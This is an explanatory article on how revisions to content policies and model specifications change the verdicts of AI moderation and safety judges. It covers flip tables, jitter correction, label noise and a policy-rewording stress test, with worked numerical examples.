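# How content policy revisions change the verdicts of AI judges

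## Policies, AI judges, and what an amendment changes

An AI judge is a language model or classifier that decides whether content complies with a written policy. Social networks use these judges to check users' posts, and AI developers use them to check their own models' answers. The judge's decision on a single item is called a verdict, which is "violating" or "allowed" in the simplest case and a named category of violation in others.

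The policies are long, and their owners keep revising them. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words in the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky, 9,412 in X's, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's. AI developers also write model specifications, which describe how a model should behave, whereas usage policies describe what people may do with it. OpenAI publishes a specification called the Model Spec, and its *Model Release Notes* list four updates to the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI attributes most revisions to public feedback, ambiguities found in testing, changes in its safety policies and new products.

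An amendment is any change to the policy text intended to alter how cases are decided or to clarify how they are already decided. It should change some verdicts and leave the rest alone. This is hard to check because the policy text is only one of several things that determine a verdict.

### What a verdict depends on

The notation in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) separates most of them. The judge's input joins three texts: a task instruction I, the policy P and the content C. A model with parameters θ (its weights, the numbers that training has set) then assigns a probability that the content violates the policy:

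pθ(y = 1 | I, P, C)

Here y = 1 means a violation and y = 0 means none. Turning that probability into a verdict also requires settings, such as the cutoff above which a probability counts as a violation, or the temperature, which controls how much randomness the model uses when generating text. So a verdict depends on the content, the policy text, the prompt around that text, the judge model and its settings.

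A team that amends a policy means to change only P. But it can easily change θ as well, for example by moving to a newer judge model in the same week as the new policy. Simply comparing old verdicts with new ones then cannot separate the two effects.

The prompt around the policy is easier to overlook. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes a "prompt stack", in which instructions from the developer of the underlying model rank above those of the company that deploys it. A platform's moderation rule is therefore one instruction in a hierarchy that the platform only partly controls.

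Changing a policy's wording or punctuation without changing its meaning may alter individual verdicts even when overall accuracy stays about the same. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the same policy in several styles and tested it on 2,115 playlist requests that moderators at a large music platform had labelled. A version with altered punctuation reached an average accuracy of 0.7890 and a more concise version 0.7897, a difference well within chance. The two versions still produced different predictions for some requests, which a comparison of accuracy alone would miss, though some of those differences may be ordinary run-to-run noise.

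### Two ways a policy reaches a judge

The older kind of AI judge is the fixed-policy classifier, which learns a single policy from labelled examples. Policy experts write guidelines, annotators use them to label thousands of items, and training adjusts the model's weights until its outputs match the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It infers a rule from what the items labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from those labelled safe.

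In the notation above, the model computes pθ(y = 1 | C), which does not depend on the policy P, so amending the policy does not by itself change the model's verdicts. To apply the amendment, the platform has to rewrite the annotation guidelines, relabel old examples or collect new ones, and then retrain, test and deploy the model. Palla and colleagues note that relabelling existing data after a revision is often impractical, and if a team skips it, the training set contains labels from more than one version of the policy.

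The newer arrangement is the policy-conditioned judge, which receives the policy text along with each item. Palla and colleagues call this approach "policy-as-prompt". After an amendment, someone edits the text, and the judge receives the new version with the next item, without retraining. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models with downloadable weights, works this way. Each model takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, when it launches new models, often starting with stricter policies and adjusting them as it learns more about the risks in use.

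How much time this saves depends on the testing. Neumann and colleagues point out that somebody still has to write the new prompt, evaluate it and try it out before deployment, and they argue that a prompt alone gives no guarantee of behaviour. (How well judges in fact follow a new policy text is a matter for experiment, and later sections take it up.)

Judges that reason over a written policy have not replaced trained classifiers. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning over a policy takes time and computing power. It therefore uses both in sequence. Small, fast classifiers pick out content in a domain of interest, such as biology or self-harm, and Safety Reasoner then examines that content. If a revision widens a category to include material that the small classifier never learned to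 pick out, editing the policy text accomplishes little, because that material does not reach the judge that has the new text.

A judge is not necessarily policy-conditioned just because its prompt has a slot for policy text. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, on 1,000 randomly sampled Bluesky posts. It scored an F1 of 0.14, while the general model Meta built it from scored 0.44. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations caught; 1 is perfect.) Supplying Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap. The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning fixed one taxonomy of harms in the weights and new policy text could not override it, so in practice this judge behaves like a fixed-policy classifier.

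A hybrid approach puts past decisions in the prompt for the model to generalise from. In the same study, the best version did about as well as written instructions on the random posts, with an F1 of 0.59 against 0.60 for Google's Gemini 3.5, but at roughly three times the cost and time. For a platform that amends its policy often, the more serious drawback is probably that the stored decisions go out of date. The model doesn't need retraining after an amendment, but someone has to go through the precedents and remove or re-decide those that the amendment overturned.

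### Kinds of amendment

Amendments differ in which verdicts they should flip. A verdict flips when it differs between two runs on the same item. The examples in the table come from an imaginary discussion forum.

| Kind of amendment | Example | Verdicts that should flip |
|---|---|---|
| Category widened | The ban on weapon sales now covers pepper spray | Allowed to violating |
| Category narrowed | The ban on weapon sales no longer covers kitchen knives | Violating to allowed |
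| Exemption added | Museums may post photographs of weapons in their collections | Violating to allowed, but only where the condition holds |
| Threshold moved | Moderators now remove repeated insults, where one used to be enough | Violating to allowed; the reverse if the threshold drops |
| Categories merged or split | "Nudity" and "pornography" become "adult content" | None between violating and allowed; the category name changes |
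| Wording clarified | "Minors" becomes "people under 18" | None, except on items that the old wording left open |

If an amendment only widens a category of prohibited content, no item should move from violating to allowed, so any such change is an error, whatever the item contains.

Real policy updates are messier than the table, because a new version rarely contains just one amendment of one kind. OpenAI's Model Spec update of October 27, 2025 widened the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania. An answer that encouraged a user's delusion might have passed under that section before, but a judge working from the new text should fail it. The same release also added a section on users' ties to other people and clarified when a model may treat a tool's output as carrying authority. The update of August 18, 2026 narrowed what counts as a breach by removing outdated guidance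 written for older models, and widened it by adding a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Anyone who wants to know which verdicts should change therefore has to check the amendments clause by clause.

A revision that appears only to rename something can also change the rules. In September 2025, OpenAI renamed the top authority level in the Model Spec from Platform to Root and placed it above System, which had previously ranked equally with it. When a system message (standing instructions that come before the conversation) conflicts with a root-level rule, the correct answer may now differ, and a judge that treated the update as only a renaming would miss the difference.

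People also make the opposite mistake and read a new rule into a change of wording. On October 29, 2025, OpenAI revised its usage policies to "reflect a universal set of policies across OpenAI products and services", according to its change log. Rumours spread that ChatGPT could no longer give medical or legal advice. The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reported the company's denial, and Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported that some lawyers had celebrated a ban when the update was "more a change in wording". An AI judge given the reworded text may well make the same mistake and start to flag answers that were fine the day before.

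Merging categories should not affect whether a judge finds a post violating or allowed, but it removes a distinction on which judges often differ. When Majumdar and colleagues compared two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, Qwen often labeled posts "porn" that Gemma had labeled "sexual" or "figurative". Merging those categories would remove these disagreements from the statistics even though neither model had changed. Splitting a category would add disagreements in the same way.

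### An amendment as concept drift

Machine learning has an older vocabulary for rules that change under a classifier. Concept drift is a change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and correct labels. Write x for a piece of content and y for its correct label (the right answer this time, where earlier y stood for the judge's estimate of it). In the definition that Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, use, drift has occurred between times t₀ and t₁ if for some x

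pₜ₀(x, y) ≠ pₜ₁(x, y)

The joint distribution is p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x), and either factor can change. Real drift is a change in p(y|x), the relationship between content and its correct label. Virtual drift is a change in p(x), the mix of incoming content, while p(y|x) stays the same. Usage varies, and Gama and colleagues list several older meanings of "virtual". In *Learning under Concept Drift*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) add the case in which both change at once, and note that this happens in many applications.

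Gama and colleagues illustrate the difference with the example of a property news reader who is looking for an apartment. If a new editor changes the style of the articles, the reader still wants articles on the same subjects, so only the inputs have shifted. If the reader buys a home and starts planning a holiday, articles on holiday homes become relevant and articles on primary homes stop being relevant, even though the news has not changed.

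Comment moderation has both virtual and real drift. *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) classes new slang and new targets of abuse as virtual drift, and describes this as the more likely kind. Its examples of real drift are new hate speech regulations and a manager's decision to raise the threshold for restricting comments. Each of these is an amendment in the sense used here, or causes one.

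An amendment is therefore a real drift whose date and cause are known. In contrast, Lu and colleagues define drift as change "in unforeseen ways", and much of the field's work is on detecting it. The Drift Detection Method, for instance, tracks a classifier's error rate and raises an alarm when the rate rises significantly. A platform that has just amended its policy already knows about the drift, so it does not need an alarm. Measuring the error rate also requires correct labels under the new policy, and the platform has few of these in the first weeks. Monitoring the incoming posts would not help either, because an amendment does not change p(x) on the day it takes effect.

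The platform does not know where p(y|x) has changed, though for most content it has not. An exemption for museums, for example, changes the correct label of only a few photographs on the forum. Users may also start to post differently once they learn of the new rule, which introduces virtual drift. A raw count of removals before and after the amendment will then mix the effect of the rule with the effect of the change in posting.

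Since p(y|x) is a probability, it can fall between 0 and 1 for cases where competent people disagree. In the Bluesky study, two of the researchers independently labelled every post and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.813 (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect), so some posts were contestable even for people who knew the policy well. A good clarification moves p(y|x) towards 0 or 1 for such cases and leaves it unchanged for settled ones.

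### One post and one clause

Suppose a forum's policy includes the rule "Posts that contain a slur violate this policy." A user writes that a man on the bus shouted a slur at her, and she quotes the word. Her post violates the rule. On March 1 the forum adds a clause: "A post that quotes a slur in order to report abuse directed at its author does not violate this rule." The correct label for her post is now "allowed".

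Suppose the forum uses a fixed-policy classifier with a cutoff of 0.5. Its training examples included many posts with slurs, and annotators had marked nearly all of them as violating. The classifier gives her post a 0.94 probability of violating the policy. On March 2 it gives the post 0.94 again, because neither the post nor the weights have changed.

The forum could raise the cutoff to 0.95. Her post would get through, and so would every piece of real abuse that scores between 0.5 and 0.95.

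Retraining is the right remedy, but it can fail if the forum leaves the old labels in place. Suppose the old training set has 600 posts in which people report abuse against themselves, all marked violating, and annotators add 50 new ones marked allowed. About 92 percent of these examples still have the old label, so a classifier that fits them well will keep removing such posts. The forum has to find and relabel the 600 old posts, or at least take them out of the training set.

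With a policy-conditioned judge, the forum adds the clause to the policy text on March 1, so the judge's input includes the exemption the next time it reviews her post. A judge that applies the exemption correctly finds that the post contains a slur, that she is quoting it, and that the abuse was aimed at her, then returns "allowed".

An amendment may still fail to change the judge's verdicts. The instruction above the policy may contain a year-old line telling the judge to treat every slur as a violation. The prompt may include a worked example that the forum decided under the old rule. Or the model may have learned such a firm notion of hate speech in training that one added sentence does not change it.

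The judge may also apply the amendment too broadly. Another user quotes a slur that a man shouted at the user's cousin. The exemption covers only abuse directed at the author, so the verdict should stay "violating", even if that seems odd. (The forum's policy team may find it odd enough to amend the policy again.) A judge that now allows both posts is following the general direction of the clause but ignoring its condition.

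## Telling required verdict changes from errors

The judge that allowed both slur reports flipped two verdicts, but the exemption required only one of those flips. Counting flips doesn't distinguish the required change from the error. The forum also needs to know the correct verdict on each post under both the old and new policies.

### The flip table

Research on model updates already sorts flips, but it assumes that each item's correct answer stays the same. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) compares an old classifier with its replacement on the same items. A positive flip turns a wrong prediction into a right one, a negative flip turns a right prediction into a wrong one, and the negative flip rate is the share of all items that flip negatively. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) adds flips from one wrong answer to another, which it treats as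 benign. When correct answers are fixed, a classifier that changes no predictions makes no new errors. But after a policy amendment, a classifier that still applies the old policy has a negative flip rate of zero on the old labels and gets every affected post wrong.

The correct answer therefore needs a date. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, a study from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, give one to everything that depends on the policy. At time t there is a policy in force, a set of possible labels Yₜ, and a label yᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ for each post xᵢ. The evaluation set is

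Dₜ = {(xᵢ, yᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾)}

and the accuracy of a judge f is the expected share of posts on which its verdict matches the label of the same date:

Accₜ = E[ 1{f(x) = y⁽ᵗ⁾} ]

The symbol 1{·} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. An accuracy figure is incomplete without t, because the same verdicts can score well against y⁽ᵗ⁾ and badly against y⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾.

With both labels in hand, the forum can sort every post by whether its correct answer changed and whether its verdict changed.

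| | Verdict changed | Verdict stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer changed** | Required flip, made | Missed flip |
| **Correct answer stayed the same** | Spurious flip | Stable verdict |

Two ratios summarise the table:

flip recall = required flips made ÷ all required flips

flip precision = required flips made ÷ all flips

Flip recall falls when the judge keeps applying the old rule, and flip precision falls when it changes verdicts that should have stayed the same. Neither measure is much use alone, since a judge that reversed every verdict in the archive would have perfect flip recall.

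The table assumes that the old verdict was right. If the old judge wrongly allowed a post that the amendment now permits, the verdict already fits the new policy, and a flip would make it wrong. If the old judge wrongly allowed a post that remains prohibited, a flip would correct the mistake, but it would count as spurious in the table. The simplest remedy is to tally separately the posts whose old verdict was wrong.

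The set of labels Yₜ can also change. When a revision merges categories, the forum has to translate the old labels into the new ones, or every post in those categories will seem to have a new correct answer. When a revision splits a category, someone has to review its posts again, because the old label could become either of the new ones.

### Ten thousand archived posts

In a hypothetical archive of 10,000 posts, the judge flagged 1,200 under the old policy, all correctly, and missed no violations. The amendment allows 300 of the flagged posts and prohibits 100 that the old policy allowed. Verdicts on the other 9,600 posts should not change, because 900 violate both versions and 8,700 violate neither. Under the new policy, the judge should flag 1,200 − 300 + 100 = 1,000 posts.

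The forum now runs the judge with the new policy text.

| Posts, by correct answer | Number | Verdicts flipped | Correct new verdicts | Flagged now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating, now allowed | 300 | 250 | 250 | 50 |
| Allowed, now violating | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Violating under both policies | 900 | 90 | 810 | 810 |
| Allowed under both policies | 8,700 | 90 | 8,610 | 90 |
| All posts | 10,000 | 490 | 9,730 | 1,010 |

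The judge made 250 + 60 = 310 of the 400 required flips, so its flip recall is 77.5 percent. It made 490 flips in all, so its flip precision is 310 ÷ 490, or 63.3 percent. It missed 90 required flips and made 180 spurious ones, for a total of 270 wrong verdicts.

The total number of flags hides most of the judge's errors. The judge flags 1,010 posts when the correct number is 1,000, a violation rate of 10.1 percent instead of 10.0. But 140 of those flags are wrong (50 on posts that the amendment should have cleared and 90 on posts that were never in question), and the judge misses 130 violating posts, so the total is off by only 10.

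Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. The judge gets 97.3 percent of verdicts right, but a judge that ignored the amendment would get 96 percent.

Splitting flip precision by direction also helps. The judge newly cleared 340 posts, and 250 of those changes (74 percent) were correct. It newly flagged 150 posts, and only 60 of those changes (40 percent) were correct. The pooled figure of 63.3 percent hides the fact that most users who lost a post because of the rerun would have a good case on appeal.

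The numbers are invented, but errors do cancel this way in practice. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared 1,707 evaluations of compressed models (smaller, cheaper versions of a model) with those of the originals. Accuracy was exactly the same in 145 of them, but in 128 of those, some answers had changed from right to wrong or the reverse. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 from wrong to right. Exact ties happen by chance more easily on small tests, as the paper notes.

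Rewording a question or adding irrelevant text can also change a model's answers without changing its average accuracy. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared models' answers to a question with their majority answer across paraphrases, and found mismatches on up to 23.12 percent of items where accuracy had not changed. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of test questions. The average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, changed by 0.0 points, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by an average of 19.7 points after a correction for noise.

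All three studies concern tests with fixed answers, where a change in the total is at least a warning sign. A forum that has amended its policy expects the total to change, so it would see a fall from 1,200 flags to 1,010 as success.

### Subtracting jitter

The amendment caused only some of the 180 spurious flips. Language models can give different verdicts on identical input, even at a temperature of zero. A judge's jitter is the share of verdicts that differ between two runs on the same input. Suppose the forum reruns the judge with the old policy and 120 of the 9,600 stable posts flip, a jitter of 1.25 percent. Since 180 of the same posts, or 1.875 percent, flipped under the amended policy, only about 60 of those flips can be attributed to the amendment.

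Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, call the difference the excess flip rate:

excess flip rate = P(flip after the policy text changes) − P(flip on an identical rerun)

They estimate jitter by running the identical prompt three times and counting how many of the three pairs of verdicts disagree. They prove that the corrected estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions would equal the true rate of flips beyond jitter. The proof requires that the items be an independent random sample and that the runs be independent of each other. The correction can reverse a comparison between judges. When the researchers reworded a policy without changing its meaning, about 8 percent of the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini flipped, against 4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, but after subtracting jitter the rates were 1.1 and 3.6 percent.

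A little algebra shows what the subtraction can miss. Suppose the judge calls a certain post violating with probability a under the old policy and b under the new one. Two runs under the old policy disagree with probability 2a(1 − a). One run under each policy disagree with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves

(b − a)(1 − 2a)

For a post that the judge nearly always allows, the excess is close to the true shift. If a is 0.02 and b is 0.12, for example, the excess is 0.096 and the true shift is 0.10. But if a is 0.5, the excess is zero for any value of b. The excess can also be negative when the judge becomes more consistent, as when a is 0.3 and the new wording lowers b to 0.05, which gives −0.10. An excess near zero is therefore good evidence of stability on clear-cut posts. It is weak evidence on contestable posts, where it is better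 to run the judge many times under each policy and compare a with b directly.

The two comparisons must also use the same kinds of verdicts. Weng and colleagues use the majority of the three reruns as each item's reference verdict, which is a sensible way to reduce noise but makes the reference steadier than a single run. For a post with a = 0.9, two single runs disagree 18 percent of the time, while a single run disagrees with a majority of three about 12 percent of the time. Anyone who compares new single verdicts with old majority verdicts and then subtracts the disagreement between single runs will subtract too much.

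Jitter also inflates flip recall. A judge that ignored the amendment would still flip about 5 of the 400 posts by chance if those posts had the same jitter as the stable ones. The real number is probably higher, because amendments often concern posts that were already hard to decide.

The 120 verdicts are still wrong, but leaving them out raises flip precision from 63.3 percent to 310 ÷ 370, or 83.8 percent. The higher figure is a fair estimate of how cleanly the judge applied the amendment, and the lower one describes what happened to users. A team can reduce jitter by taking the majority verdict of several runs, but the other 60 spurious flips call for a review of the policy text. Because the subtraction works on rates, it cannot identify which 60 posts those are.

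The rerun must use the same judge model, prompt and settings. If the forum changed its judge model along with the policy, it needs an experiment that varies the two separately, and a significance test to check whether an excess of 60 in 9,600 could be due to chance.

### Why old labels cannot score a new policy

Filling in the flip table requires labels under the new policy, which cost money. Measuring how well the judges agree with the old-policy labels already in the archive avoids this expense, but it produces a poor ranking of the judges on the 10,000 posts.

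| Judge | Posts flagged | Agreement with old labels | Accuracy under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the amendment | 1,200 | 100% | 96.0% |
| The judge in the example | 1,010 | 95.1% | 97.3% |
| Applies the amendment perfectly | 1,000 | 96.0% | 100% |

The judge that ignores the amendment agrees most often with the old labels, but on the 400 posts whose correct answer changed, every such agreement is a mistake. A team that tuned its prompt to maximise agreement would select the wording that did most to cancel the effect of the new clause.

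Agreement with old labels remains a reasonable test for the other 9,600 posts, but the forum can't identify them without checking posts against the new clause.

Past human decisions can be a poor target even when the policy has not changed, because moderators do not decide from the written rules alone. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) examined more than 193,000 decisions that a moderation model had made offline on Reddit content, using a second model to check whether the written rules supported each one. A decision counted as defensible if a rule clearly authorised it, or if the rules were ambiguous and could reasonably support it. When the moderation model approved posts that moderators had removed, about 80 percent of the approvals were defensible. In about 6 percent of cases, the moderation model and the moderators agreed on a decision that no written rule supported.

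The 80 percent figure favors the model because it includes cases where the rules would also have supported removal. The check is also somewhat circular because it uses one language model to assess another. O'Herlihy and Català, who work at Reddit, tested the checker against people's ratings on only 30 cases and found a correlation of 0.66. But the conclusion that moderators enforce norms missing from their policy does not depend on the exact figure.

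Platforms often write an existing practice into the policy, which complicates the flip table. Suppose a forum's moderators have spent a year removing posts that advertise unlicensed tattooists, although no rule covers them, and the forum then adds one. For a judge that follows the text, the correct answer changes from allowed to violating. But the moderators had already labeled these posts violating, so anyone who builds the flip table from the old labels will see no change in the correct answer and will count the judge's correct flips as spurious.

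A clause that only clarifies the policy raises a different problem, because some posts had two defensible verdicts before it was added. In a second experiment, O'Herlihy and Català had the same model check the same 37,286 decisions from the community r/AskReddit against three versions of its rules. The opposite decision would also have been defensible in 18.2 percent of cases with only the rule titles, 8.8 percent with short descriptions added, and 7.4 percent with the full text, including exceptions and examples. If a clarification settles that such a post violates the policy, a judge that had allowed it must change its verdict and a judge that had flagged it must not, though neither was wrong before. Whether a change is required depends on the old verdict as well as the amendment, so these posts are best scored on the new verdict alone.

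### When the labels contain errors

New labels do not fully separate required verdict changes from errors, because annotators make mistakes too. When most posts' correct verdicts stay the same, even small error rates can produce many false changes. *Noise-adjusted turnover in estimated networks* (Amed and Banerjee, 2026) describes a similar problem in economic networks that researchers estimate once for each of two periods. Any link that an estimate wrongly includes or omits can look like a change in the economy. In one example, a network of 150 links does not change, and each estimate catches 95 percent of real links and wrongly reports 1 percent of absent ones. About 109 links still appear to have changed.

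The formula works for any yes-or-no state that someone observes twice with error. Let s be the probability that annotators label a violating post as violating, and q the probability that they label an allowed post as violating. If their errors in the two rounds of labelling are independent, the expected number of apparent changes is

2q(1 − q)N₀₀ + 2s(1 − s)N₁₁ + [s(1 − q) + (1 − s)q]T

where N₀₀ is the number of posts allowed under both policies, N₁₁ the number violating under both, and T the number whose correct answer changed. In the archive these are 8,700, 900 and 400. With s = 0.95 and q = 0.01, the three terms come to about 172, 86 and 376. The labels therefore show 634 required flips where there are really 400, and 258 of them are false.

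A judge that applied the amendment perfectly would make only 376 of the 634 apparent required flips in these labels, a flip recall of 59 percent. Its flip precision would be 94 percent.

If the error rates are known, Amed and Banerjee can correct the count. Their adjustment uses only the number of apparent changes, the number of posts labelled violating in each round, and the two rates. For the archive, it recovers 400. The result is sensitive to mistakes in the rates. If the forum believed q was 1.2 percent when it was actually 1 percent, the adjusted figure would be about 364.

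Errors that recur in both rounds reduce the number of apparent changes without making the labels more accurate. An annotator who misreads a sarcastic post under the old policy will probably misread it under the new one, so the two labels match and no false change appears. When hurried annotators produced the old labels and experts produce the new ones, many corrections of old mistakes will look like effects of the amendment.

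Published audits suggest that error rates of a few percent are realistic, and perhaps optimistic. In *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for judges that must apply changing policies to images, annotators reviewed the labels and considered 95 percent of them reasonable. The rest included ambiguous cases and faulty prompts as well as wrong labels. People who labelled the images without seeing the official answers matched them 88 to 90 percent of the time. If 5 percent of the labels in a 10,000-post archive are doubtful, that is 500 labels, more than the 400 flips that the amendment requires.

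*CourtGuard* (2026) found larger problems in older datasets. It examined items that its judge flagged under the safety policies of OpenAI or MLCommons, an industry consortium, but that the dataset labeled differently. Researchers changed a label only when three human auditors unanimously accepted the judge's reasoning. The paper reports flip rates of 14.67 percent for BeaverTails and 14.44 percent for ToxicChat, two public safety datasets. The audit looked for errors in one direction only, and the auditors saw the judge's argument before deciding, which may have swayed them. Some of the overturned labels may also have been right under the guidelines the original annotators followed, in which case the audit counted policy changes as labeling errors.

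A forum can remove many false required flips by having someone reread each post whose two labels differ. In the example, that means 634 posts, which would take one moderator a few days. This check would not find the 24 posts whose correct answer changed but whose labels stayed the same because of an error in one round.

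## Experiments that reword a policy or move its threshold

A team can test a judge on some policy changes without labels under the new policy, which cost money and contain mistakes. A rewrite that keeps the policy's meaning should change no verdicts, and one that only loosens the policy should change verdicts only from "unsafe" to "safe". Weng and colleagues, who proposed the excess flip rate, built a stress test on those two expectations. Their figures support a milder conclusion about rewording than the one they draw, and a less reassuring one about thresholds.

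### The stress test

The judges in this study rate trajectories as "safe" or "unsafe". A trajectory is a record of the requests an AI agent received and the actions it took. The trajectories come from two public benchmarks with human labels, ASSEBench and R-Judge. ASSEBench has 1,476 safety trajectories that people labelled twice, once by a strict standard and once by a lenient one. Weng and colleagues call a trajectory clear if its two labels agree and ambiguous if they differ. Only about a tenth of ASSEBench is ambiguous, so the researchers oversampled those cases and took 150 of each kind. They took another 200 trajectories from R-Judge, which has one label for each.

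Every judge started from the same base policy, which lists six kinds of unsafe conduct, such as helping with illegal activity, sharing user data beyond what the user authorised, and taking a consequential action the user did not verify.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500 trajectories. Of three other small, cheap models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged 200 each, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged 300, of which 245 gave usable results. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, also judged 200. Each judge rated each trajectory three times under the base policy, at temperature zero, and once under each of five rewrites. The three identical runs provide the jitter figure and the reference verdict. The four smaller judges also rated 200 ASSEBench trajectories each under another rewrite, which adds metadata.

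The examples in the table start from the clause "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization."

| Rewrite | What changes | Example | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, syntax | Active becomes passive, or clauses swap places | Private information "must not be shared by the agent" | Yes |
| T2, synonyms | Words give way to others of equal force | "Must not" becomes "is prohibited from" | Yes |
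| T3, softer verbs | The obligation weakens | "Must not" becomes "should avoid" | No |
| T4, exceptions first | The exception moves to the front | The clause opens with the case where authorization exists | Yes |
| T5, safe first | Safe conduct comes before unsafe conduct | The clause opens with an agent that verifies before sharing | No |
| T6, metadata | Irrelevant notes surround the policy | A version number, a review date, an evaluator ID | Yes |

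Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-thinking, wrote the rewrites, and three annotators compared them with the original on six dimensions: the force of the obligation, the conduct it covers, the exceptions, who has to justify the conduct, the default verdict when the facts are uncertain, and how serious an act must be to count. A rewrite under T1, T2 or T4 passed only if all three annotators agreed that all six were unchanged. On the first attempt 97 percent passed, and the model redid the rest until they passed too.

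This is a much stricter check than most studies of wording attempt, though it has gaps. The researchers state that every rewrite in the main analysis passed, but they describe annotating only 500 pairs of all kinds, and three meaning-preserving rewrites for each of 500 trajectories would make 1,500. Perhaps many trajectories shared a rewrite. The worked example for synonyms is also too loose. It turns "private information" into "confidential data" and "authorization" into "consent", and a lawyer would object to both. Annotators also found that 30 percent of the T3 and T5 rewrites, which should change the meaning, preserved it on all six dimensions.

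### Rewrites that keep the meaning

The table gives jitter for each judge and then the excess flip rate, in percentage points above that jitter.

| Judge | Jitter | Syntax | Synonyms | Exceptions first | All three pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
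| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The pooled effect is statistically significant for Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini, but only Gemini's exceeds 5 points, which Weng and colleagues had set before the study as the smallest effect of practical importance. The effect also appears on clear trajectories, not just hard cases. The pooled excess on clear trajectories was 2.7 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3 for Claude Haiku, 3.7 for DeepSeek and about 6.5 for Gemini, all statistically significant.

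Moving the exceptions to the front worsened results the most for every small judge except Gemini, although GPT-5.4-mini's 2.7-point change could be chance. In one case, an agent had copied public-health material from a website into a blog post. The human labels were "safe" under both standards, and DeepSeek agreed in all three reruns and after the syntax rewrite. It returned "unsafe" after the synonym rewrite and again with the exception in front, citing the agent's failure to verify that it was authorized to republish. Opening a clause with authorization probably leads the judge to require it everywhere.

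Such a flip can also improve a verdict. In another example, an agent correctly refused an illegal request, and the judge labeled the refusal unsafe in every run under the base policy. When the exception came first, the judge returned "safe", which is surely the right answer. Excess flips measure how much the wording affects verdicts, but not which wording gives better ones.

Weng and colleagues' summary says that meaning-preserving rewrites flip "up to 9.1%" of verdicts above jitter. Their table has a larger figure, 10.4 points for Gemini on syntax, but the smaller one is more reliable. When the researchers collected fresh data to check their jitter estimates, DeepSeek's excess for exceptions first came out at 9.5 points, while Gemini's for syntax fell to 2.1. They note that the companies serving these models may have changed them in between. Gemini also returned unreadable output in 153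 of 735 comparisons. Counting all of these as flips would raise its pooled excess from 7.6 to 26.6 points, which is the worst case for a platform that needs a verdict every time.

GPT-5.6 Sol had no excess, which is the most encouraging result in the study but weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers calculated that detecting an excess of 3 points takes about 477 trajectories, and Sol judged only 200. Using the majority of three runs as the reference also lowers the estimate. With a jitter of 6.3 percent, a judge that ignored wording completely would score between −3 and 0, so Sol's −0.8 could reflect a real effect of about 2 points.

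*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) raises a related worry about subtracting jitter, which is that "noise masquerades as stability" in a judge that often disagrees with itself. It does not interpret any result where a judge agrees with itself less than 90 percent of the time. All five judges in the stress test agree with themselves at least that often, but GPT-5.4-mini and Sol, which look the steadiest under rewording, have the highest jitter.

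The judges ranked differently under another policy. The researchers wrote a second base policy around ASSEBench's own risk categories and ran the four small judges on 150 trajectories. GPT-5.4-mini went from the smallest pooled excess to the largest, at 6.1 points. Claude Haiku's pooled excess fell to 0.5 points, but its jitter rose from 0.7 to 7.6 percent. So a platform can't rely on a jitter figure measured under someone else's policy, or even under its own previous one.

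### From strict to lenient

For the threshold test, Weng and colleagues wrote two versions of the base policy that cover the same six kinds of conduct. The strict version forbids sharing user data unless the user has authorised that exact recipient. The lenient version forbids it only when there is clear evidence that the user did not authorise the recipient, or when sharing the data causes significant harm.

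| Judge | Verdicts flipped | Unsafe to safe | Safe to unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 141 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 122 | 1 |
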